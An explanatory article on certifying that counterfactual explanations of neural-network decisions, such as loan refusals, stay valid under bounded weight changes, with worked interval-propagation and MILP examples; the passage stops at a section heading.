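# Verified robustness certificates for counterfactual explanations of neural networks

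## What does a certificate for a counterfactual explanation promise?

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is a changed version of a person's data for which a machine-learning model would make the opposite decision. Researchers have proposed counterfactuals for loan decisions, recruitment and medicine, because someone who is refused can use one to see what to change. Researchers also use the term "recourse" when the person can make the changes.

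In *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank's neural network that rejects a loan applicant who is 25 and unemployed and has a low credit rating. According to the counterfactual explanation, the network would have accepted her if her rating had been medium and her age and employment status the same. Suppose she spends a year raising her rating to medium, and meanwhile the bank retrains the network on newer loans. She reapplies with exactly the profile the bank described, and the new network rejects her.

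Leofante (2023), in *Robust Explainable AI*, describes the bank's position as a dilemma. The bank can honour the old advice, which newer data may contradict, or discard it and upset the customer who followed it. A certificate lets the bank prepare for this before it gives any advice. It is a proof that a counterfactual is valid for every model in a stated set, or for a stated share of those models at a stated confidence. A counterfactual is valid for a model if that model assigns it to the desired class. The base model is the one in use when the bank gives the advice.

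Such failures are common in experiments. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) generated ordinary counterfactuals for neural networks, then trained new networks on shifted data. The shifted data were a corrected version of a German credit dataset, later small-business loans from California, and student records from a second Portuguese school. Nearly every counterfactual was valid for the original network, but only 47% to 52% were valid for the new one.

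Advice can also go wrong if, for example, a person follows it only approximately or two equally accurate models disagree about it. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes model change as the most studied of these problems, and it is the one that certificates over weight changes address.

### Why the nearest counterfactual breaks easily

The counterfactual x′ for an applicant's data x is usually defined as the nearest valid input, meaning the input that minimises a distance d(x, x′) among those the base model assigns to the desired class. The distance is used as a proxy for the effort the applicant would need to make the change. A common distance adds up the changes to the individual features after putting them on the same scale.

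When features can vary continuously, the nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to the other. If it lay inside the region that the model accepts, the applicant could take a small step back towards her present data and still be accepted, so a nearer counterfactual would exist. If retraining moves the boundary even slightly into the accepted region at that point, the model will reject an applicant who follows the advice.

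*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two features that computes the score −x₁ + x₂ and accepts when the score is zero or more. An applicant at (0.7, 0.5) scores −0.2. Raising the second feature to 0.7 brings the score to exactly zero, so (0.7, 0.7) is a valid counterfactual. If retraining changes the first weight from −1 to −1.01, the score at that point falls to −0.007 and (0.7, 0.7) is no longer a valid counterfactual.

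### Parameters, the margin and the size of a change

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the nodes in the inner, or hidden, layers then replace any negative result with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which together are the network's parameters. The output node's sum is called the margin. The sigmoid function then converts the margin into a score between 0 and 1. A margin of zero gives a score of 0.5, the usual threshold for acceptance, so a counterfactual is valid exactly when its margin is zero or more.

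Another example from Jiang and colleagues' 2024 paper is a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU nodes and one output. Its biases are zero, and its weights make the margin max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). An applicant at (1, 2) has a margin of −1, and the counterfactual (2.1, 2) has a margin of 0.1. If only the weight connecting the first hidden node to the output changes, dropping from 1 to 0.95, the counterfactual's margin falls to −0.005. If all six weights move by 0.05, each in its most damaging direction, the margin falls to about −0.52.

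A norm measures the distance between a network's original parameter vector, θ, and its changed one, θ′. The largest-change norm, ‖θ′ − θ‖∞, is the biggest change to any single parameter. The Euclidean norm, ‖θ′ − θ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When all six weights in the example move by 0.05, the largest change is 0.05 and the Euclidean distance is about 0.12. When every parameter in a 10,000-parameter network moves by 0.05, the Euclidean distance is 5. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows far more change under the largest-change norm, because every parameter can move by 0.05 at once. Jiang and colleagues used that norm in all their 2022 experiments.

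### Three kinds of guarantee

Fix a radius δ, the largest change allowed to any single parameter. The allowed set Δ then contains every network with the same architecture as the base model whose parameters satisfy ‖θ′ − θ‖∞ ≤ δ. A counterfactual is Δ-robust when it is valid for every one of them. Writing m(x′, θ′) for the margin of x′ under parameters θ′, the condition is:

m(x′, θ′) ≥ 0 for every θ′ in Δ.

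The set contains infinitely many networks, but one calculation can sometimes show whether a counterfactual is valid for all of them. Take the two-feature model again, with δ = 0.1. Both features are positive, so the score is lowest when both weights are as low as Δ permits, which gives −1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. At (0.7, 0.7) this is −0.14, so the counterfactual is not Δ-robust. At (0.7, 0.86) it is 0.004, which proves that the counterfactual is valid for every allowed model. To get this guarantee, the applicant must raise her second feature by 0.36, whereas 0.2 would be enough for the base model. For networks with hidden layers, Jiang and colleagues replace each parameter with the interval of values it may take, a construction they call an interval abstraction.

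With this guarantee, the bank could tell the applicant, "If you reach this profile, any update that moves no parameter by more than δ will still approve you." The applicant cannot judge whether δ is generous, but the bank can, by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones after each retraining. This also shows the bank whether the guarantee still applies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a bank would set Δ based on the updates it typically makes.

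A weaker guarantee tolerates some failures inside Δ. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, draw models at random from Δ and infer from the sample that a counterfactual is valid for at least a share R of the set, with confidence α:

Pr[m(x′, θ′) ≥ 0] ≥ R, for θ′ drawn at random from Δ.

In the experiments, R, the minimum share of models in Δ for which the counterfactual must hold, is 99.5%. The reliability of the sampling, α, is 99.9%, so a counterfactual that holds for less than 99.5% of the models would pass the check less than one time in a thousand. The bank could say, "We are 99.9% confident that this advice holds for at least 99.5% of the updates we allow for."

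The 99.5% is a share of the networks in Δ, not the applicant's chance of getting a loan. Marzari and colleagues at one point equate the failing share of Δ with the probability that retraining produces a failing model. That would require retraining to pick networks from Δ the way the random sampler does, but retraining fits the network to data. The bank's retrained network could be in the failing 0.5% or outside Δ altogether.

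Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, drop the limit on parameters. They define a distribution over fully retrained models, which the user specifies by listing what may vary: the random seed, the training settings, the training data. The guarantee is that a model M′ drawn from this distribution keeps the counterfactual valid with at least a chosen probability p, again at a stated confidence:

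Pr[M′ assigns x′ to the desired class] ≥ p, for M′ drawn from the retrained models.

Here the bank could tell the applicant something close to what they want to know, such as "If we retrain in one of the ways we have listed, you have at least a 90% chance of approval." The weak point is now the list, because the 90% no longer applies if the bank later retrains on data from a recession that the list didn't cover. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) also treats the new model as random, but its assumptions are about the new model's outputs, which must match the base model's on average and vary little on realistic data.

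Δ-robustness is the stronger of the two guarantees over weight changes, because a counterfactual that is valid for every model in a given Δ is also valid for any share of them. Neither guarantee necessarily covers fully retrained models, which may lie outside Δ. A counterfactual can also stay valid for a high share of retrained models and still fail for some network inside Δ.

### Sound and complete checks

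A certification procedure is sound if it never certifies a counterfactual that can fail, and complete if it certifies every counterfactual that cannot fail. If the procedure is unsound, the applicant may receive certified advice that fails. The bank may also discard good advice if the procedure is incomplete, and then look for a counterfactual further from her current application, so she may have to do more than necessary.

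Many checks for Δ-robustness compute the range of outputs that the models in Δ can produce for the counterfactual. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, every model accepts and the bank can issue the certificate. If the whole range is below 0.5, every model rejects. If the range straddles 0.5 and is exact, at least one model in Δ rejects, so the bank is right to refuse the certificate. But faster methods overestimate the range, so it may extend below 0.5 even when no model in Δ produces an output that low. Jiang and colleagues count every range that straddles 0.5 as a failure, which keeps the check sound whether or not the range is exact.

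Sampling, by contrast, is a complete but unsound test of Δ-robustness. A counterfactual that is valid for every model in Δ always passes, because it is valid for every model in the sample. But a counterfactual that fails for only a few rare models in Δ will usually pass too. Marzari and colleagues therefore claim only that a counterfactual is valid for a certain share of the models in Δ.

Jiang and colleagues use the word "sound" differently, which can confuse readers of their papers. They call the set Δ sound when every model in it still rejects the applicant's unchanged data. Their 2022 definition of Δ-robustness required Δ to be sound. Their 2024 paper made this optional and reserved "strictly Δ-robust" for counterfactuals that also meet this requirement.

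### From optimisation to proof

The idea of guarding against a bounded set of parameter changes is older than the certificates. Upadhyay and colleagues introduced it in 2021 with a method called ROAR, for RObust Algorithmic Recourse, which they describe as the first solution to the problem. ROAR looks for the counterfactual that minimises

max over θ′ in Δ of loss(x′, θ′) + λ · cost(x, x′),

where the loss is large when the changed model rejects x′, the cost measures the applicant's effort, and λ sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates. It searches Δ for the parameter change that does most damage to the current counterfactual, adjusts the counterfactual against that change, and repeats until the objective settles. The scheme comes from adversarial training, a way of hardening models against manipulated inputs, with the perturbation moved from the input to the parameters.

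In the neural-network experiments described above, ROAR raised validity on the new network to between 72% and 97%. It also raised the cost to the applicant to more than three times that of ordinary counterfactuals on the credit data and about twice that on the student data.

ROAR does not prove that a counterfactual is robust. For a neural network, it works on a linear approximation fitted around the applicant's data, so even a perfect answer would be about the approximation, not the network. The search may also miss the most damaging change. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) explains that gradient ascent finds a local maximum, and a worse change may exist elsewhere in Δ. The objective also trades loss against cost, so it does not require the final counterfactual to be valid for every allowed model.

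Jiang and colleagues supplied the missing proof in a 2023 AAAI paper, with the first formal method for certifying counterfactuals against model changes in neural networks. They first applied it to existing methods. For three standard generators, the share of counterfactuals that were Δ-robust fell quickly to zero, even at a tenth of the largest radius tested. More of ROAR's counterfactuals passed, but the share fell as the radius grew.

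They criticized earlier work for judging robustness on a small number of retrained models. Such a test measures empirical robustness, which is the share of counterfactuals valid for the base model that stay valid on the changed models someone actually built. This is useful evidence, and it involves real retraining, which a bound on weights does not, but it supports only limited conclusions. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, for example, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) build 25 changed models for each kind of change in their benchmark. If a counterfactual stays valid on all 25 models for one kind of change, and those models are independent draws, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only a true survival rate below about 89%. Stępka and colleagues' guarantee also rests on a sample of retrained models, but it is a certificate because they state the distribution and the confidence along with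 the result.

A certificate covers only the models in its specified set. Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that a different way of retraining could invalidate many certified counterfactuals without contradicting the guarantee.

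## How can one check cover every bounded weight change?

To certify a counterfactual for every network in the allowed set Δ, a bank can look for the network that gives it the lowest margin. If that margin is zero or more, every network in Δ accepts the counterfactual. If the margin is negative, the bank has found a network that rejects it. Finding the lowest margin takes one line of arithmetic for a linear model. For a network with hidden layers, Jiang and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

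### Linear models

A linear model has the margin w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Suppose retraining can move each weight by up to δ but leaves the bias b alone. If the feature x₁ is positive, lowering w₁ by δ takes δx₁ off the margin. If x₁ is negative, raising w₁ by δ takes off δ|x₁|. Each weight multiplies its own feature, so all these damaging changes can happen at once, and the worst margin is

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b − δ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

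If the bias can move as well, the worst margin is lower by another δ.

In the two-feature example from Jiang and colleagues, with weights of −1 and 1, no bias and δ = 0.1, the formula gives the worst margins mentioned earlier, −0.14 at (0.7, 0.7) and 0.004 at (0.7, 0.86). It also gives the largest radius the bank could certify for the second counterfactual. The base model's margin there is 0.16 and the features sum to 1.56, so the worst margin reaches zero when δ is 0.16/1.56, or about 0.103.

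If the model had a bias that could also move by δ, the divisor would be 2.56 instead of 1.56. The largest certified radius would drop to 0.0625, so (0.7, 0.86) would fail at δ = 0.1. A certificate therefore needs to state whether Δ includes changes to the biases.

A counterfactual on the decision boundary has a margin of zero, so unless all its features are zero, it fails the check at any positive radius. The front page of RobustX, an open-source Python library for comparing robust counterfactual methods, shows an example run with a small neural network in which none of the counterfactuals from the minimum-distance method passed the check, even at a radius of 0.005.

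The possible loss also depends on how the bank encodes features, because it grows with the sum of the inputs' absolute values. In their 2022 experiments, Jiang and colleagues encoded an ordered feature with k levels as k separate inputs. For someone at level i, the first i inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. An applicant who rises from level 2 to level 4 therefore has two more inputs set to 1, and in a linear model each adds δ to the margin she could lose. An input of zero adds nothing, because changing its weight doesn't affect her score.

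Jiang and colleagues report their two-feature example as ranges of the score after the sigmoid. For the counterfactual (0.7, 0.7), the margin runs from −0.14 to 0.14, so the score runs from 0.465 to 0.535. They give the range as 0.45 to 0.53 and say that the counterfactual falls in the undesired class. By their own definition, a range that straddles 0.5 belongs to neither class, so the result is "undefined". They are still right that (0.7, 0.7) is not Δ-robust. Their other two ranges, 0.42 to 0.48 for the applicant's original data and 0.50 to 0.58 for (0.7, 0.86), are correct to two decimal places.

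### Replacing each weight with an interval

In a network with hidden layers, later weights multiply values that earlier weights have already affected, so the linear formula no longer works. Jiang and colleagues adapted a construction from *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Afzal, 2020). Prabhakar and Afzal wanted to verify neural networks that control physical systems such as autonomous vehicles, and needed smaller networks to make this feasible.

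Prabhakar and Afzal's method merges several nodes into one and gives the merged connection an interval of weights wide enough to cover the originals. In their example, four connections with weights 7, 8, 10 and 11 join one pair of nodes to another. Merging each pair leaves a single connection with the interval from 14 to 22. The method doubles the original range of 7 to 11 because the merged node replaces two nodes that each contributed to the sum. They called the result an interval neural network and proved that it can produce every output of the original network.

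Jiang and colleagues' interval abstraction has the same nodes and connections as the base model, but it replaces each parameter θᵢ with the interval from θᵢ − δ to θᵢ + δ. An input then produces a range of margins instead of a single one.

Their ReLU network from earlier has the margin max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). With δ = 0.05 and the biases kept at zero, the first hidden node's weight of 1 on x₁ becomes the interval from 0.95 to 1.05, and its weight of 0 on x₂ becomes the interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For the second hidden node, the two intervals are swapped. A connection with a weight of zero has no effect in the base model, but retraining can give it some influence, and the abstraction allows for that.

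Interval propagation calculates a lower and an upper bound for each node, one layer at a time. For the counterfactual (3, 2), the steps are:

- The first hidden node lies between 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.75 and 1.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.25.
- The second hidden node lies between −0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.75 and 0.05 × 3 + 1.05 × 2 = 2.25.
- Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU leaves them as they are.
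- The margin is lowest when the first node is at its minimum with an output weight of 0.95, and the second is at its maximum with an output weight of −1.05. This gives 0.95 × 2.75 − 1.05 × 2.25 = 0.25.

The worst margin is positive, so (3, 2) is Δ-robust. For (2.1, 2), the same steps give 0.95 × 1.895 − 1.05 × 2.205 ≈ −0.52, the worst margin mentioned earlier.

With the second feature held at 2, the worst margin is 0.85x₁ − 2.3 for counterfactuals in this range. The applicant starts at (1, 2). The base model would accept her once her first feature reached 2, but she needs about 2.71 to get a certificate. If the biases could also move by 0.05, the worst margin at (3, 2) would drop from 0.25 to 0.10, which is still enough for a certificate.

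### Where interval propagation is too cautious

Interval propagation is sound, because the true value of every node lies within its bounds. But the bounds can be wider than necessary, since the method records a separate range for each node and doesn't record how the nodes depend on each other.

An example network has a single input, which equals 1. One hidden node, h, receives the input and feeds two nodes, a and c, in a second hidden layer. The margin is a − c + 0.5. All the weights have magnitude 1, the biases are fixed, and δ is 0.1. In the base model, h, a and c all equal 1, so the margin is 0.5.

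Interval propagation bounds h between 0.9 and 1.1, then bounds a and c each between 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The lower bound on the margin is 0.9 × 0.81 − 1.1 × 1.21 + 0.5 = −0.102, so the counterfactual fails the check.

No network in Δ has a margin that low. For a to be 0.81, h must be 0.9, and for c to be 1.21, h must be 1.1, but both nodes receive the same h. For any given h, the lowest possible a is 0.9h and the highest possible c is 1.1h, so the lowest margin is

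0.9 × 0.9h − 1.1 × 1.1h + 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.4h.

This is smallest when h is 1.1, where it equals 0.06. The counterfactual is Δ-robust, and the bank would have been wrong to discard it. Interval propagation can certify it up to a radius of about 0.083, while the true limit is about 0.112.

Interval propagation is exact for a network with one hidden layer and one output node. Each hidden node has its own incoming weights and the input is fixed, so one node can be at its minimum while another is at its maximum. The output weights can also take their worst values independently. Jiang and colleagues used networks of this kind in their main 2022 experiments, so interval propagation would have given the same answers as their MILP. Their 2024 experiments used two hidden layers, where the answers can differ.

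Some methods tighten the bounds without solving a MILP. Symbolic interval propagation passes formulas from layer to layer instead of just pairs of numbers, so it can account for a and c both depending on h. *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks* (Bondalakunta and Prabhakar) generalises star sets, a geometric method already used for networks with ordinary weights, to networks with interval weights. This method still overestimates the range of outputs, so a counterfactual that fails such a check might be Δ-robust.

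Testing only the extreme values of each weight can miss a network that rejects the counterfactual. Suppose the input is 1 and the first hidden node computes h = max(0, w), where w is 1.05 and is the only weight that can change. The next layer computes max(0, h − 1) and max(0, 1 − h), and the margin is their sum minus 0.03. With δ = 0.1, w can be anything from 0.95 to 1.15. The margin is 0.02 at w = 0.95, 0.02 for the base model and 0.12 at w = 1.15, so the bank would find that all three networks accept the counterfactual. But when w is 1, the margin is −0.03 and the network rejects it.

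### The mixed-integer program, line by line

The MILP avoids both problems by treating each node's value as an unknown that every later node shares. If the weights were unknowns too, the program would no longer be linear, because the network multiplies weights by node values. Prabhakar and Afzal found that they could leave the weights out. For given incoming values, the lowest and highest weights determine the range a node can reach, and the program only needs to keep the node within that range.

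The program has one variable v for the value of each node. Each hidden node also has a variable q that must be either 0 or 1. When q is 0 the node is on, meaning that the ReLU passes its sum through, and when q is 1 the node is off and its value is zero. For a hidden node with incoming values u₁, …, uₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b, Jiang and colleagues write four constraints:

1. v ≥ 0
2. v ≤ M(1 − q)
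3. v ≤ (w₁ + δ)u₁ + … + (wₙ + δ)uₙ + (b + δ) + Mq
4. v ≥ (w₁ − δ)u₁ + … + (wₙ − δ)uₙ + (b − δ)

M is a constant larger than any value that can occur in the network, and it lets q turn lines 2 and 3 on and off. When the node is on, q is 0 and the term Mq disappears from line 3. Lines 3 and 4 then keep v between the lowest and highest sums that the allowed weights can produce. Line 2 only requires v to be at most M, which has no effect. When the node is off, q is 1, and lines 1 and 2 force v to be zero. Line 3 has no effect because M is so large. Line 4 still applies, so the node can be off only if some allowed weights bring its sum to zero or below.

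The output node has no ReLU, so it needs only lines 3 and 4, without the Mq term. The program fixes the inputs at the counterfactual's features and minimises the output node's value. It leaves out the nonlinear sigmoid because the margin alone determines whether the counterfactual is valid.

For the network above, with δ = 0.05, fixed biases and the counterfactual (3, 2), the program is short. Apart from the requirement that h₁ and h₂ are not negative, the constraints are:

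- First hidden node: h₁ ≥ 2.75, h₁ ≤ 3.25 + Mq₁ and h₁ ≤ M(1 − q₁).
- Second hidden node: h₂ ≥ 1.75, h₂ ≤ 2.25 + Mq₂ and h₂ ≤ M(1 − q₂).
- Output node: y ≥ 0.95h₁ − 1.05h₂ and y ≤ 1.05h₁ − 0.95h₂.

Neither node can be off, because an off node outputs zero and the lower bounds on h₁ and h₂ are both above zero. The solver's lowest y is again 0.25, at h₁ = 2.75 and h₂ = 2.25.

In the network where interval propagation was too conservative, the constraints on the second hidden layer include a ≥ 0.9h and c ≤ 1.1h. The same h appears in both, so the solver cannot set h to 0.9 in one and 1.1 in the other. The minimum margin is 0.06, at h = 1.1, a = 0.99 and c = 1.21.

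If M is too small, line 2 can exclude node values that real networks in Δ produce, so the program may miss the worst network and certify a counterfactual that can fail. Prabhakar and Afzal suggest calculating a safe value from the size of the weights, biases and inputs. A needlessly large M causes a milder problem. Solvers treat a variable as whole if it is within a small tolerance of a whole number, and the program multiplies that error by M. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and an M of 10,000 (the default in the RobustX check), a node that is supposed to be off could have a value of 0.1. This loosens the constraints, so it can only lower the minimum. The bank might then reject a good counterfactual, but it would not certify a bad one.

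### Why the minimum is exact

The first half of the proof shows that the check is sound. Running the counterfactual through any network in Δ gives node values that satisfy the four constraints, so that network's margin is among the values the program minimizes over. The program's minimum therefore cannot be higher than the true worst margin.

The second half shows that for any set of node values satisfying the program, some network in Δ produces them. Suppose a node is on and its value is, for example, 40% of the way from its lower bound in line 4 to its upper bound in line 3. Setting each of its incoming weights and its bias 40% of the way up its own interval produces exactly that value. If the node is off, its weights and bias are set to their lowest values. By line 4, the resulting sum is zero or less, so the ReLU outputs zero. No two nodes share an incoming weight, so these settings never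 conflict, and together they make up a complete network.

Every parameter of this network is within δ of its original value, so the network belongs to Δ under the largest-change norm. The program's minimum is therefore the margin of a network in Δ. If the minimum is negative, that network rejects the counterfactual, so the check is complete as well as sound. Prabhakar and Afzal prove the corresponding result for a single layer of an interval neural network.

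The argument relies on each weight appearing only once in the calculation. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at many places in an image, and the program would let one weight take different values in different places. The certificates would still be sound, but the bank might refuse some that it could have issued. The hidden nodes must also use an activation function that linear constraints can describe, such as ReLU, so Jiang and colleagues limit their method to models that a MILP can represent.

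### Euclidean limits

The proof fails if the bank limits the Euclidean norm of the change instead of the largest change to any parameter. The parameter vector then stays within a ball of radius δ around its original position. No parameter can move by more than δ, so the interval abstraction still covers every network in Δ. But the abstraction is a box that also contains networks outside the ball. At a corner of the box, all d parameters have moved by δ, so the Euclidean distance from the base model is δ√d.

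A network with 21 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 nodes and one output has 881 parameters, so the corners of its box are almost 30δ from the original network in Euclidean distance. If the bank allowed a Euclidean change of up to 5 in a network with 10,000 parameters, and gave each parameter an interval of ±5, the check would have to cover networks as far as 500 away.

These certificates are still valid, since a counterfactual that holds for the whole box also holds for the ball inside it. But the check is no longer complete, so it can reject a counterfactual that holds for the whole ball. For a linear model, the worst margin over the ball is the current margin minus δ times the Euclidean length of the feature vector. The counterfactual (0.7, 0.86) has a length of about 1.109, so it is valid for every model within a Euclidean distance of 0.144, but the interval abstraction certifies it only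 up to 0.103. At δ = 0.12, the worst margin is about 0.027 over the ball but about −0.027 over the box, so the counterfactual fails the check.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are exact for the largest-change norm but can include networks beyond the Euclidean limit. They define Δ-robustness by the output of the interval abstraction, so under a Euclidean limit a counterfactual can be valid for every network in Δ without being Δ-robust.

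### Negative inputs

Lines 3 and 4 rely on the assumption that raising a weight raises the node's sum, which is true only if the incoming value is not negative. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the assumption always holds after the first hidden layer, but the person's features can be negative. Prabhakar and Afzal make the same assumption in their proof without stating it.

The mistake can produce a false certificate. For a linear model with weights of 1 and 1 and no bias, a counterfactual at (1, −0.9) has a margin of 0.1. With δ = 0.1, line 4 gives a lower bound of 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = 0.09, so the counterfactual passes. But the most damaging allowed change lowers the first weight to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.1. The margin is then 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09, so the counterfactual fails under an allowed model.

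It can also lead to a false refusal. If the only feature and its weight are both −1, the margin is 1 and the true worst margin is 0.9. The printed constraints require the output to be at least 1.1 and at most 0.9, so the program has no solution.

When the counterfactual is fixed, the repair is simply to subtract δ|xᵢ| for each feature from the first layer's lower sum, as in the linear formula, and add it to the upper sum. If a search algorithm treats the counterfactual's features as unknowns, the absolute values need constraints of their own.

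Jiang and colleagues did not need this repair in their experiments because they rescaled continuous features to between 0 and 1 and encoded the others as zeros and ones. A bank that standardised its features by subtracting the mean would need it, since every below-average value would become negative. Even with rescaling from 0 to 1, a new applicant would have a negative input if their value was below the lowest in the training data.

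The documentation for the RobustX function that sets up the constraints neither requires inputs to be non-negative nor mentions any adjustment for negative ones, so it is unclear whether the public code handles them correctly. A bank whose data includes negative inputs could first run the library on a small network whose worst margin it has calculated by hand. If the solver finds no optimal solution, the RobustX check reports that the counterfactual is not robust. This is safe, but contradictory constraints then give the same result as a genuine failure. The check also differs slightly from the published test. It requires the minimum to be above zero rather than at least zero, and it lets the user set separate limits for weights and biases.

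### Strict Δ-robustness

Strict Δ-robustness also requires every network in Δ to reject the applicant's original data. To test this, the bank runs the same program with the original data as the input and maximises the margin instead of minimising it. The condition holds if the maximum is below zero.

In the two-feature example, the applicant at (0.7, 0.5) has a margin of −0.2. Changes within Δ can raise it by at most 0.12, to −0.08, so (0.7, 0.86) is strictly Δ-robust for her. In the ReLU example, the applicant at (1, 2) has a maximum margin of −0.55, so (3, 2) is also strictly Δ-robust.

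Whether an applicant meets the extra condition does not depend on the counterfactual. Suppose another applicant is at (0.7, 0.6) and has a margin of −0.1. Changes within Δ can raise her margin to 0.03, so at least one allowed model would accept her as she is. No counterfactual can then be strictly Δ-robust for her, however far it is from the boundary. The stricter definition therefore excludes the applicants closest to being accepted, although an ordinary Δ-robust counterfactual would still protect them.

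Jiang and colleagues originally argued that robustness becomes "vacuous" if a model change alters the decision on the original data. Their 2022 algorithm didn't look for a counterfactual in such cases, and they chose the largest radius for their experiments so that at least 50 test cases kept their original decision under every model change in Δ. They also noted that when a case fails this condition, only a few models in Δ might be responsible. They later relaxed the condition because, as their 2024 paper explains, many applications don't need it. The weaker definition is usually enough for the applicant. She still gets the loan, though her effort may have been unnecessary if the new model would have accepted her anyway.

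### More than two classes

A model that chooses between several classes can have one output node for each and assign an input to the class with the highest output. A counterfactual for a desired class is Δ-robust if that class has the highest output, or ties for it, in every allowed network.

Jiang and colleagues find the lowest possible output for the desired class and the highest possible output for each other class across all allowed weight changes. The counterfactual passes if the desired class's lowest output is at least as large as the highest output of every other class. With three classes, this takes three optimisation problems, one minimisation and two maximisations.

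Their example uses two hidden nodes like those in the ReLU network above and three output nodes, again with δ = 0.05 and fixed biases. The base model puts the input (2, 2) in the second class, and the counterfactual (3, 1) is meant to move it to the first. Before the final softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities without changing their order, the ranges for the counterfactual are:

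| Class | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| First (desired) | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Third | −2.60 | −1.40 |

The counterfactual is Δ-robust because the lowest output for the first class, 1.40, is above the highest for the second, 0.82. It is also strictly Δ-robust because, for the original input, the output for the second class is never below 0.70 and neither of the other two can exceed 0.60.

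This test is sound but not complete, even though the MILP calculates each range exactly, because the network that gives the desired class its lowest output may not be the one that gives a rival class its highest. In an example network from Jiang and colleagues' 2022 paper, the desired class has output y₀ = max(0, x₀ − x₁), the rival class has output y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀), and δ is 0.1. At (2.6, 2), y₀ is at least 0.126 and y₁ is at most 0.106, so the counterfactual passes, as the paper reports.

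The counterfactual (2.5, 2) fails the test even though every allowed network assigns it to the desired class. It fails because y₀ can be as low as 0.045 and y₁ as high as 0.095, but these extremes require different networks. The second hidden node is always off at this point, so both outputs are multiples of the first hidden node's value, which lies between 0.05 and 0.95. The output y₀ is at least 0.9 times that value and y₁ is at most 0.1 times it, so in any one network y₀ exceeds y₁ by at least 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

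An exact test would minimise the desired output minus each rival output, under the same constraints. The counterfactual is Δ-robust if none of these minimums is negative. This test requires solving one fewer optimisation problem than comparing the separate ranges. With two classes, it requires solving only one, as does a network with a single output node.

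## How are certified counterfactuals found, and how much more do they ask of people?

A bank can use the check to test whether a given counterfactual is Δ-robust, but to advise an applicant it also has to find one that passes, preferably close to her present data. Researchers have done this by moving an ordinary counterfactual outwards until it passes, picking a past applicant whose data passes, searching directly for a counterfactual that holds under the worst allowed network, and training the network so that its own counterfactuals pass. With each method, the applicant usually has to change more than she would for the nearest counterfactual.

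### Why a larger radius means a longer move

For a linear model, the worst margin is the base model's margin minus δ times the sum of the features' absolute values. Suppose an applicant has a negative margin m and positive features that add up to s, and she raises one feature that has a positive weight w. Each unit of increase adds w to the base model's margin, but it also adds δ to the amount that retraining could take away. To get a certificate, she needs an increase of

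(|m| + δs) / (w − δ).

A larger radius δ makes the top of this fraction bigger and the bottom smaller, so the required increase grows. In the earlier two-feature example, m is −0.2, s is 1.2 and w is 1, so the required increase is 0.27 at δ = 0.05, 0.36 at δ = 0.1 and 0.55 at δ = 0.2. If features run from 0 to 1, her second feature can rise by at most 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, so she cannot get a certificate this way at δ = 0.2. Once δ is as large as w, no increase is enough.

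She could lower her first feature instead, which has a weight of −1. For the base model, a change of 0.2 is enough either way. But lowering a positive feature also reduces how much retraining could take away, so the denominator becomes |w| + δ and she needs a change of only 0.29 at δ = 0.1. Requiring a certificate can therefore affect which option requires the smallest change. If debt and income had equal and opposite weights, for example, paying off debt would take a smaller change than raising income.

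Raising δ can also only remove counterfactuals from those that pass when the network has hidden layers, because the larger set of allowed networks contains every network in the smaller one.

### Moving outwards until the check passes

Jiang and colleagues built their first certified counterfactuals in 2022 by putting the check inside existing generators. Their 2024 version works with any generator that has a setting for balancing closeness against validity:

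1. Generate a counterfactual and run the check.
2. If it passes, return it.
3. If it fails, change the setting so that the next counterfactual is farther away, and try again.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the last counterfactual, even if it has failed.

They applied this wrapper to three generators. GCE uses gradient descent, which improves a counterfactual in small steps. PROTO does too, but it also steers towards typical members of the desired class. MCE solves a MILP to find the nearest counterfactual exactly. The wrapped versions are called GCE-R, PROTO-R and MCE-R.

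The wrapper can run out of rounds before it finds a counterfactual that passes, although a longer search might have found one. It then returns an uncertified counterfactual, so the bank needs to record whether the last check succeeded.

The wrapper also relies on the assumption that a more distant counterfactual will be more robust, which is not always true. Suppose a generator raises a positive feature that has a weight of 0.05, and δ is 0.1. Each unit of increase adds 0.05 to the base model's margin but takes 0.05 off the worst margin, so the counterfactual moves further from passing.

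Gradient descent can also settle on a counterfactual that is better than its neighbours but still fails. On a dataset about adult incomes, Jiang and colleagues found that none of GCE-R's counterfactuals and only 9% of PROTO-R's passed at the larger of two radii they tested. MCE-R's always passed at its target radius in experiments on all four benchmark datasets, but this is not guaranteed. MCE-R also stops at the first counterfactual that passes, so a closer one may exist between its last two steps.

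### Picking a past applicant

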